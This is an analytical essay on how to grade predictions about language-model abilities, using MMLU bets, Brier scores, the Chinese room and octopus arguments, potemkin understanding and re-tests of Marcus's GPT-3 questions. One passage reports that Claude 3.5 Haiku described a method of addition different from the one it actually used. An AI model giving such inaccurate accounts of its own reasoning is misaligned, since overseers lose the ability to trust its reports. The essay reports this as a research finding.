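# Why predictions by AI skeptics and proponents are hard to score, and what fair scoring would require

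## What makes a prediction about AI gradeable

Since about 2019, researchers, executives and commentators have made competing public predictions about what large language models will be able to do, how soon, and what they will remain unable to do. Skeptics and proponents both claim that events have proved them right, often citing the same events. Much of this disagreement comes from how they worded their predictions.

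A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is in a stretch of text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its guesses better match the words that come next. The trained model writes text, including exam answers and code, by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text.

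OpenAI built the three models at the centre of the dispute. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page of fluent prose before drifting off topic. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion and could often do a new task after a handful of examples in its input. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and OpenAI did not disclose its size. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, an exam that shows how much the models improved. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper's estimate for experts was about 89.8%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% after extra training on question-answering data, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4.

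The scaling hypothesis is the view that more data, computing power and parameters will produce most of the abilities that current models lack. ("Scaling" has since come to cover other things too.) In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave it quantitative support by showing that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as those three quantities grow. Later that year, the essayist Gwern Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence for the hypothesis as a whole. But better text prediction does not by itself establish any particular ability, and skeptics emphasize this point. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the models lack a stable picture of the world. The linguist Emily Bender argued that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, and Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that word prediction will not lead to human-level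 intelligence. Skeptics hold that models of this kind lack some ability or will not gain it by growing, while proponents expect larger or further-trained models of broadly the same kind to gain it.

The first MMLU results gave some support to both skeptics and proponents. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, and only the largest did clearly better, which looks a lot like an ability that appears with size. Yet UnifiedQA, which had 11 billion parameters and special training on other question sets, scored 48.9%, beating the largest GPT-3 despite having only a sixteenth as many parameters.

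### The parts of a gradeable claim

A prediction is gradeable when independent judges could tell, by a known date, whether it came true. To make this possible, it has to specify the AI system, the outcome to observe, how much of that outcome is enough, the deadline, how sure the speaker is, and who decides.

A thread from April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many members expected powerful AI soon, contains a fairly clean example of a gradeable prediction. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, or, at different odds, by the start of 2030. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) The first milestone was a model that scores above 80% on every task in the MMLU benchmark. A commenter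 who went through the list one by one predicted that this milestone would not be met by either date, arguing that some subjects offered too little structured data and too little incentive, so clearing them would take a much more powerful AI or more time.

This prediction was bold because, a month earlier, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) had reported that a model named Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on the MMLU benchmark, already above the expert forecast of 63.4% for June 2023.

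The system in the forecast can be any "model or ensemble of models", of any design, from anyone. This makes grading simple, but a success would not have shown whether scaling was the cause.

The observable result and the threshold come from the bet's written criteria, which require a public document reporting more than 80.0% on every subject. Such precision is useful because scores vary considerably with the method of testing. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, reran the exam at Stanford with nearly identical prompts for all models and got 82.4% for GPT-4 instead of 86.4%. Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn fell from 81.2% to 78.6%, so whether that model averaged above 80% depends on which run one accepts. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with ordinary prompting and 90.04% with a more elaborate technique. Barnett and Besiroglu addressed some of this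 variation by excluding results that broke the original exam's rules. They also ruled out contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data.

The bet has an exact deadline of 1 January. The comment's deadline is less exact, since "no in 2026" could also run to the end of December. The comment also gives no level of confidence, only a "no", and names no judge, though a public document is nearly enough to settle a prediction about an exam score.

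Less clear-cut results need a person to judge them, and even the forecaster can get them wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a prediction that AIs would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then found the matter "a bit more ambiguous than I assumed". Marcus's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes another bet that leaves such cases to judges, who are told not to rule out success on a task merely because no system happens to have addressed it. The MMLU criteria, by contrast, count a success only if there is a published result.

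### How the MMLU forecast turned out

The answer is yes if we use the average score. GPT-4 passed 80% early, in March 2023, on either set of figures. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported 92.3% for o1-preview and 90.8% for o1.

A condition on "all tasks" differs from one on the average score, because one weak subject out of 57 is enough to fail it. The two are easy to confuse. When Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023, a reader took GPT-4's average to mean that the MMLU condition had probably been met, and Barnett replied that he doubted GPT-4 had cleared every subject. But his own retrospective on the forecast had argued from the trend in overall performance.

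Virology matters most here. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all the exam's questions are faulty, but 57% of the virology sample was faulty, and 33% of it had the wrong answer in the key. A respondent who knew every correct answer would therefore score about 67%. The sample is small, but sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap between 67% and 80%. Ten leading models from mid-2024 scored between 55% and 60% on virology with the faulty questions included, and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone.

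The "no" was correct for those models, and on the original answer key it also looks right for January 2026, largely because of an obstacle the commenter never mentioned. A virology score above 80% would even be suspect, because Gema and colleagues note that success on faulty questions may be evidence of memorisation, which the bet's contamination rule excludes.

If a judge counted only the sound questions, the forecast would still not have been met in mid-2024, when the same ten models scored between 64% and 76% in college chemistry and between 61% and 77% in professional law. It might well be met today. The Vals AI page for *MMLU Pro*, a 14-subject successor to the exam, lists a top score of 92.38% in September 2026, but that is an average on a different test, so it doesn't settle whether a model would meet the forecast in all 57 subjects. Vals AI has also stopped running the successor on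 new models because scores have saturated. This is a problem for any forecast that runs to 2030, because people tend to stop publishing results on an exam once most models do well on it.

### Forecast, description, explanation, impossibility

The commenter's "no" is a forecast, and the remark about missing data and incentives is an explanation. One can be right while the other is wrong, as happened here. Scorecards often don't separate forecasts and explanations from each other, or from descriptions of what a system does now and claims that something is impossible.

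A description is true or false when someone makes it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 got 26% on college chemistry, and GPT-4's later results don't make that false. A scorer who marks it as a failed prediction is grading a claim about future models that they didn't make.

Explanations need a different kind of evidence. The same paper offers the guess that GPT-3 does poorly at calculation partly because it picks up facts more readily than procedures. It could state the order of operations and then get (1 + 1) × 2 wrong. To test this guess, someone would have to vary the supposed cause, for example by training a model on far more worked procedures, and see whether the errors go away. Better arithmetic in a later model doesn't refute the guess, because that model's developers may have dealt with the cause.

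An impossibility claim ("no model of this type can do it") is the riskiest kind of prediction, because a single success refutes it and no deadline ever confirms it. It also depends heavily on what "of this type" means. Unless the speaker says which changes would make a system a different type, a defender can reclassify any model that succeeds. "It won't happen by 2026" is a much weaker claim, and someone can hold it while expecting success in 2027.

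Luu separates some of these in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Zitron, a widely read critic of the AI industry, claimed in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". Luu considers this false but leaves it out of the list of predictions because it is a statement about the past. He also judges outcomes separately from reasons, since someone can have sensible reasons and a bad record, or be right every time for entirely wrong reasons. The MMLU commenter's forecast, for example, has so far come out right for the wrong reason.

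### Scoring confidence

Marking a prediction only as right or wrong ignores how sure the forecaster was. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

If someone gives an event 90% and it fails to happen, the score is 0.9² = 0.81. A forecaster who said 60% pays 0.6² = 0.36. When the event does happen, the first forecaster pays 0.01 and the second 0.16. Anyone who always says 50% pays 0.25 every time, which makes a handy reference point. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its figures are twice as large.)

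Scoring by squared error rewards forecasters for announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², where lower is better. Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so the forecaster should expect a worse score from announcing anything other than *q*.

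The MMLU commenter said "no" without giving a probability, and the commenter's score depends heavily on what probability that "no" meant. The same comment also said "no", for both 2026 and 2030, to a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1 in September 2024, so that forecast failed, provided the run followed the bet's ban on calculators. If we count the MMLU "no" as right for now, the record is one hit and one miss. If "no" meant a 0% chance of success, the two forecasts score 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. If it meant 20%, they score 0.04 and 0.64, an average of 0.34, and at 40% the average drops to 0.26.

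A bet's odds give partial information about the bettors' probabilities. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a forum member, not Gary Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000, which makes the break-even probability 5/(5 + 25), or 16.67%. An observer can infer only that one party probably put the chance of a crash above that figure and the other below it, and neither has stated a probability that anyone could score.

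The score on a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because one in ten of even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts will fail. Average scores are comparable only when people have answered the same questions, since it is easy to score well by forecasting what everybody already expects.

### Why "could" and "likely" have no score

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates in the 1950s, discovered by accident that people can attach very different odds to the same phrase. In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what that meant, and Kent said odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. In *Words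 of Estimative Probability* (1964) he proposed fixed ranges, with "probable" meaning about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had 284 experts put numbers on their forecasts so that he could score them, and he recorded the excuses they gave for their misses. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner explain what goes wrong without numbers. No outcome can prove "it could happen" wrong. "Likely" leans one way, but it might mean 55% or 95%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error is about 0.30 for a 55% forecast and 0.90 for a 95% forecast, and a speaker who only said "likely" can claim afterwards to have meant 55%.

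Vague nouns and adjectives also make predictions hard to grade. "Crash" had no agreed meaning until Remmelt and Marcus replaced it with three revenue thresholds, two of which had to be met. Under those criteria, a halving of share prices would not count by itself. *2025 in AI predictions* includes dated claims from Gary Marcus, who expects domestic robots to be "all demo and very little product", and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and writes that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Marcus doesn't say how many robots would have to be sold to exceed "very little". Anthropic says powerful systems would have intellectual abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", but gives no test for that and no probability for its forecast.

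When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, they wrote that the exam was "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost". Two and a half years later, GPT-4 came within four points of their estimate for experts, but labs were still reporting MMLU scores in late 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues never said how many years would count as enduring, so this evidence can't settle whether they were right.

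## Claims that a system does not understand

Skeptics often say that a language model doesn't really understand what it writes. This statement is very hard to score on its own, because it doesn't specify what a future model would have to do to prove it wrong. People also use it to make three different claims.

Some people who say a system does not understand mean that it has no inner experience, or that its words mean nothing to it, however well it performs. No behaviour could refute this claim, since it allows for perfect behaviour. Only philosophical arguments about what meaning and experience require can count for or against it.

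Some people who say a system does not understand mean that it reaches its answers in the wrong way, for example by matching surface patterns instead of keeping track of the situation it describes. Researchers can test this by examining the model's internal computations or by designing questions on which the two methods would give different answers.

Someone who says a system does not understand sometimes means only that it will fail at certain tasks. This is a claim about behaviour, and anyone who can run the tasks can check it.

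A person can be wrong about one of these claims and still maintain another. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, written more than three years after GPT-2, Marcus grants that many individual mistakes have gone away. He still attributes the remaining ones to a lack of world models, meaning internal representations of the current state of things and how it changes over time. The fixes count against any forecast that those mistakes would last. They also weaken his claim about world models a little, because there are now fewer errors for it to explain, but they don't settle it.

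### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a set of rules written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters by shape and copy out a reply. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. Searle argued that he would be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program and still wouldn't understand Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

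A common objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system (Searle, the rules and the paper) understands Chinese. He replied that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Other critics proposed connecting the program to cameras and mechanical arms, and Searle replied that this would only add more symbols. Whether these replies succeed depends largely on how far one trusts intuitions about a man who can memorise a rulebook of that size.

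Searle assumes in his Chinese room argument that the system's answers are perfect, so better chatbots can't settle the argument. He never predicted that computers would be bad at Chinese, so GPT-4's good Chinese doesn't count against him, and a skeptic who relies on his argument shouldn't get credit when a model fails.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, go further than Searle, because they expect the behaviour to fail as well. By a language model they mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. Their argument goes roughly like this:

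1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic expressions and something outside language, above all the intentions that speakers use the expressions to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intention behind it.
2. A language model's training data contain only the expressions, which Bender and Koller call "form".
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough signal to work out what lies on the other side of the relation.
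4. So a language model can't learn meaning, and more text won't help.
5. People keep having new things to say about a changing world, so a system without meaning will eventually give itself away.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well read sense into that. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. They argue that the octopus has nothing useful to send in this case.

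They also tried GPT-2 in the octopus's place, using the 774-million-parameter version, about half the size of the largest. They wrote a prompt in which a man chased by a bear asks a survivalist what to do with his sticks, and printed the first five continuations. One advised him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Others told him to strap the sticks to his chest or place them over his head. One gave no advice beyond the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and then turned into a news story about the bear's rescue. When the prompt was "Three plus five equals", four of the five continuations began with seven, six, ten and five, and the other did not begin with a number.

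If a later model continued the bear prompt with good advice, that wouldn't weaken the argument much. People have written a great deal about surviving bear attacks, so a defender can say that the model reworded some of it and that the test wasn't sensitive enough. Bender and Koller allow for this when they write that memorised responses may earn high scores in evaluations that don't demand perfection. Julian Michael makes a related point in his reply, *To Dissect an Octopus*, calling the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic".

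Bender and Koller write that the sum is beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This claims that a behaviour is impossible, so one success refutes it. GPT-3, in its original form, was a pure language model by their definition. In OpenAI's tests, published in 2020, it got every two-digit addition right when its input included solved examples. A defender could object that solved examples indicate which relation between strings to look for. Bender and Koller raise this possibility for other cues, such as the "tl;dr" that prompts a model to summarise. But the examples are still text and add nothing about the world outside it, so on a plain reading the forecast failed within the year.

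The failure shows that doing sums does not require meaning, that meaning can be learned from form alone, or both. Bender and Koller's discussion of machine translation suggests they would choose the first explanation. They acknowledge that their conclusion would seem to be in trouble if systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no paired translations, translated as well as systems that had the pairs. But they add that accurate translation might not require understanding. Anyone can say the same about each new task that models succeed at. Once someone has said it about every task, the claim that models do not understand no longer predicts behaviour and looks much like Searle's.

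In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the first premise. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a model can learn such relations from text. Bender and Koller partly concede a gap in the second premise. They had argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub couldn't learn to execute programs, because it never sees what the programs output. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state the expected output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that these tests provide partial grounding, but only for a learner whose developer has equipped it to recognise them. Other writing also reports the results of people's actions, so form and grounding aren't sharply distinct.

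The argument also covers fewer systems than either side tends to assume. Developers now train most leading models on images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as text. Bender and Koller say that a system could conceivably learn meaning from form combined with grounding data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. So a success by one of these models doesn't refute their argument, and a skeptic can't cite their octopus thought experiment as proof that such a model doesn't understand.

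### LeCun's object on a table

Yann LeCun's argument is also about what text leaves out, but he explicitly said "never" about a simple example. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he imagined putting an object on a table and pushing the table. He said it is "completely obvious to you that the object will be pushed with the table", and added, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He said a machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", is "never going to learn about this".

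LeCun's remark about the world's texts was doubtful when he made it, since physics textbooks explain why a crate moves along with the truck that carries it. His forecast hasn't done well either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handles this sort of physical reasoning with ease, though he presents this as obvious, not as the result of a controlled test. GPT-4 also isn't quite the text-only system LeCun described, because OpenAI trained it on images too.

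On a narrow reading, LeCun predicted that no text-trained model would ever be able to give the right answer about what happens to the object. A text-only model that reliably answers this question and close variants of it would prove him wrong. On a broad reading, he predicted that no machine will become intelligent from text alone and used the table as an illustration, so a right answer about it would barely affect his claim. The context supports the broad reading, because just before the example he said that the information about the world in text is "tiny compared to what we need to know". IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports him later making the general claim with a different illustration, that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text.

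Still, the narrow reading is the literal one. LeCun gave the example, said that models would never learn it and explained why. A fair scorer would grade the example and the general claim separately, without counting a failed example against the general claim or using that claim to excuse the failure.

Testing the narrow reading today would require new questions, because the interview transcript is itself a text that states the answer. Some should have an obvious answer that is wrong, as when someone jerks the table hard enough that the object slides or falls off. The broad reading needs different evidence, some of which LeCun has described. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records his complaint that AI systems can't learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher in one go, as a ten-year-old can.

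### Performance and competence

Since the 1960s, linguists following Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker produces on a given occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Likewise, a language model may fail to show an ability it has. It may also give right answers without having the ability they suggest.

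GPT-2's completions of "Three plus five equals" don't show whether it had learned anything about the sum, because most of them read like scenes from stories, and characters in stories can get sums wrong. *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to different sentences. GPT-2 assigns a much higher probability to "Polar bears are found in the Arctic" than to the same sentence about the tropics. The Arctic sentence also gets a higher probability than "Polar bears are not found in the Arctic", but apparently because "not found" is the rarer phrase. The post concludes that GPT-2 associates polar bears with the Arctic whether or not a sentence says they live there, a finding that a yes or no answer to "does it understand?" would leave out.

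*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) measured both kinds of mismatch in OpenAI's o3. It used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. When o3 received the puzzles as text, at medium reasoning effort, 68.4% of its correct grids came with the rule the puzzle's designers intended. Another 22.4% came with a rule that fitted the examples but wasn't the intended one, and 9.2% came with a wrong rule. Accuracy alone would overstate how often o3 had found the intended idea. When it received the puzzles as images, the opposite problem was common: 28.9% of its incorrect grids came with the intended rule, so o3 had stated the idea and then failed to carry it out. (A stated rule may not be the one a model used, so these figures are also indirect.)

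A system can fail a test because of a step unrelated to the ability being tested. In theory-of-mind tests, the system must work out what a character in a story believes, which may differ from what is true. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) used a system that first converts each story into a formal record of events, and then examined 40 of the remaining failures. In 13 of them, the system had misread the story or lost track of events. In the other 27, the record was correct but the reasoning about beliefs was wrong. A critic who took all 40 as evidence that the models can't reason about beliefs would be wrong in about a third of the cases.

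### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the claim "it doesn't understand" measurable. It begins with why exams work on people. A course covers far more than an exam can test, but people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

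"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant string 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that no person could answer correctly without having *f\**. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend, if it answers the whole keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from *f\** on some other string. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of models if models misunderstand in the same ways people do.

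Mancoridis and colleagues used correct definitions as their initial test of understanding. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They were then asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, in tasks such as producing an example under given constraints and editing something so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They failed each of these two tasks 40% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

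The models misclassified about 27% of examples. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because it doubles error rates on yes-or-no questions, so that 1 means no better than guessing. Without the doubling, the rate is no worse than the other two. The paper also doubles the error rate in a second, automated experiment, in which models wrote new questions related to MMLU questions they had got right, answered them and then graded their own answers. The headline rate there is 0.62, which *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, converts back to 0.31. The post also points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are more coherent. When asked whether their own examples fitted a concept, o3-mini contradicted itself about 2% of the time and GPT-4o about 32%.

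The conclusion depends on a comparison with people that the experiment doesn't make. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to the worry that their tasks are too hard by showing mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. That's a reasonable reply for the rhymes, but they didn't measure how often people make errors on these tasks. Plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to say how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered correctly (third cousins) and then marked its answer wrong, as many people who know what a second cousin is might do. The formal definition also allows no slips, since a single wrong label means that an interpretation isn't *f\**. The error rates are good evidence that these models define concepts much more reliably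 than they use them, but it's less certain that this pattern is foreign to human understanding.

Newer work uses the same idea, and its results are just as hard to interpret. *PotARCin* (2026) applies it to grid puzzles, treating each puzzle's rule as the concept. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models can detect falsified definitions. All of the models missed 69 of them, though according to the paper, people would also struggle with some of the subtler ones. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition after supplying the missing part in its own reasoning. It is unclear whether this counts as a failure of understanding, since the model missed the error but had the right definition.

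### Evidence about the mechanism

Researchers can sometimes learn how a model works by testing carefully chosen behaviour. IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?* describes a study by Ashesh Rambachan's team, which trained models on taxi routes in New York and on moves in the board game Othello. The team checked whether a model recognises when two routes lead to the same junction and when they end in different places, as a model with a coherent map should. The models gave good directions but failed these checks. When the team closed just 1% of the streets, the accuracy of one model's directions fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A person whose directions were nearly always right before the closures would almost certainly know the map, but the model didn't have one in the same sense.

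Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel computations, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit, which combine to give 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation instead gave the standard school method of carrying the one.

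This finding counts against the claim that such a model can only repeat sums it has memorised, and against taking the model's account of its own method at face value. It doesn't establish that the model understands addition, because skeptics and proponents haven't agreed on which mechanisms would qualify as understanding. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it can't yet show how a model reaches most of its answers.

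### When proponents infer understanding

The same test applies to proponents who conclude from a model's good behaviour that it understands. The blogger Scott Alexander reran Marcus's GPT-2 questions on a newer model in *My Bet*. His later post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), written after he won a wager on image generators, gives a clear version of the proponents' argument. He thinks models progress from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and that once the patterns are as deep as the ones people can match, "we call that 'real understanding'".

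If this is a definition, it sets aside Searle's question without answering it, and no image could show that it's right. If it is a claim about mechanism, correct images are only indirect evidence for it, as the taxi study shows. If it is a claim about behaviour, it can be graded, and Alexander himself reports that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He suggests that the model has something like a limit on working memory, and admits that he can't prove this. He may be right, but his explanation separates competence from performance, and a skeptic can use the same distinction to discount a success. If proponents can always excuse failures and skeptics can always dismiss successes this way, no result will change either side's mind.

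Alexander offers one piece of evidence of the right kind. He observes that models often fail where people do, and can multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones. Under the condition that Mancoridis and colleagues set out, exams designed for people would be fair tests of models if models' mistakes generally resembled people's. But models and people can fail at similar points while using quite different methods, and Claude doesn't add the way schools teach. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a study in which models frequently couldn't answer questions about text that AI had generated. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, calls this a paradox, because people have to understand something before they can write it correctly.

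Both camps need a premise that connects behaviour to understanding. One such premise is that only a system that understands can do a certain task. Under this premise, success is evidence of understanding, which proponents want, and "it doesn't understand" becomes a forecast that the system will fail, which skeptics need if they want credit for a prediction. Failure counts against understanding under a different premise, that any system that understands can do the task. Mancoridis and colleagues rely on this second premise when they treat a botched rhyme as revealing, and Alexander rejects it when he excuses the fox.

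To score LeCun's table example, the two sides would have to agree before the test whether answering a varied set of new questions about objects on moving surfaces requires a grasp of basic physics. If LeCun agreed that it does and a text-only model then passed, he would have to concede that the model had learned some physics from text. If he didn't agree, a pass could still refute his forecast about what text-trained models will learn to answer, but it wouldn't show whether they understand physics.

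## Published failures read as forecasts

Skeptics often publish a model's silly answer to an easy question and conclude that the model lacks something important. The answer shows how one model behaved on one day, and it supports a prediction only if later models will share the cause of the mistake. A critic who names that cause and says which future systems will have it has made a forecast that someone can grade. If the critic does neither, readers tend to supply the forecast themselves, and skeptics and proponents then argue about whether it failed.

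This happened to Gary Marcus's lists of questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which other people kept running on newer models.

### The two lists

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus credits GPT-2 with fluency and some correct answers, such as completing "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". But GPT-2 also gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two, 24 as the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each, and English as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Hamburg. Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it only repeated that A is bigger than B. Marcus also reported an accuracy of about 20.6% on his own pilot benchmark.

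He called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment" testing an idea he traced to John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, with very little built in. He concluded that "so far it has failed". He wrote that current systems "have no real sense of time, or place, or causality", and he called GPT-2 "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed a hybrid system that reasons with stored knowledge and explicit models of the world.

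The conclusion of Marcus's essay mentions no future model or date. But that month a reporter at The Next Web (2020) presented it as a prediction about the field's future, writing that Marcus believed deep learning, the method behind GPT-2, wouldn't get anywhere near human-level intelligence without "Deep Understanding".

GPT-3 came out a few months later. In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published six of its failures in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They put the full results online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). OpenAI hadn't given them access, so another researcher, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. He ran nearly all of the about 80 questions twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most likely continuation and once with some randomness. Of the 157 runs, Marcus and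 Davis judged 71 to be successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. In one failure, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" after a prompt in which "you" drink a glass of cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice added.

Marcus and Davis designed the questions to be hard for systems like GPT-3. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, threw out every question it handled reasonably, and kept no record of those. They disclosed all this, called their totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress. The list is good evidence that GPT-3 made this sort of mistake, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

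One version of GPT-3 had presumably failed every question kept after the first round, yet 45% of the later runs succeeded. This suggests that a question answered wrongly once will often be answered correctly on another try, even without a new generation of model.

### Running the old questions on new models

Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet*, in June 2022, that this kind of criticism goes in a cycle. A critic shows that a model fails at trivial tasks and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic moves on to slightly less trivial ones. (The post also explained a wager he had made with a reader about image generators.)

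OpenAI had given Alexander access to a newer version of GPT-3. He entered nine prompts from the GPT-2 essay, all of which GPT-2 had failed, and counted between five and seven right answers. On the six failures from the magazine article, he counted four right answers and gave half credit for a fifth. He also tried a similar question alongside each one to check that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's examples by hand.

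The count of "between five and seven" is imprecise partly because some prompts were unclear. The newer GPT-3 still completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a sensible guess. When he rewrote the prompt to ask about the person's first language, GPT-3 answered English. So the original prompt partly tested whether the model could recognize a reasoning test.

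Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had re-tested only old failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. Within days they ran the whole list again, this time with 80 questions at a single setting. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, up from 45%. They agreed that the newer version gave fewer bizarre answers, but it did worse on some questions. When asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

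They were right about this, and their own list from 2020 shows how much it matters. Two of the four questions that Alexander counted as clearly fixed were about a table too wide for a doorway and a glass of lemonade stirred with a cigarette. The original GPT-3 had already given acceptable answers to both at the other setting. If 45% of failed questions pass on a second try anyway, six of them will produce at least four passes about a quarter of the time without any improvement in the model. (This is a rough figure, since AI Dungeon didn't run on exactly the same version of GPT-3.)

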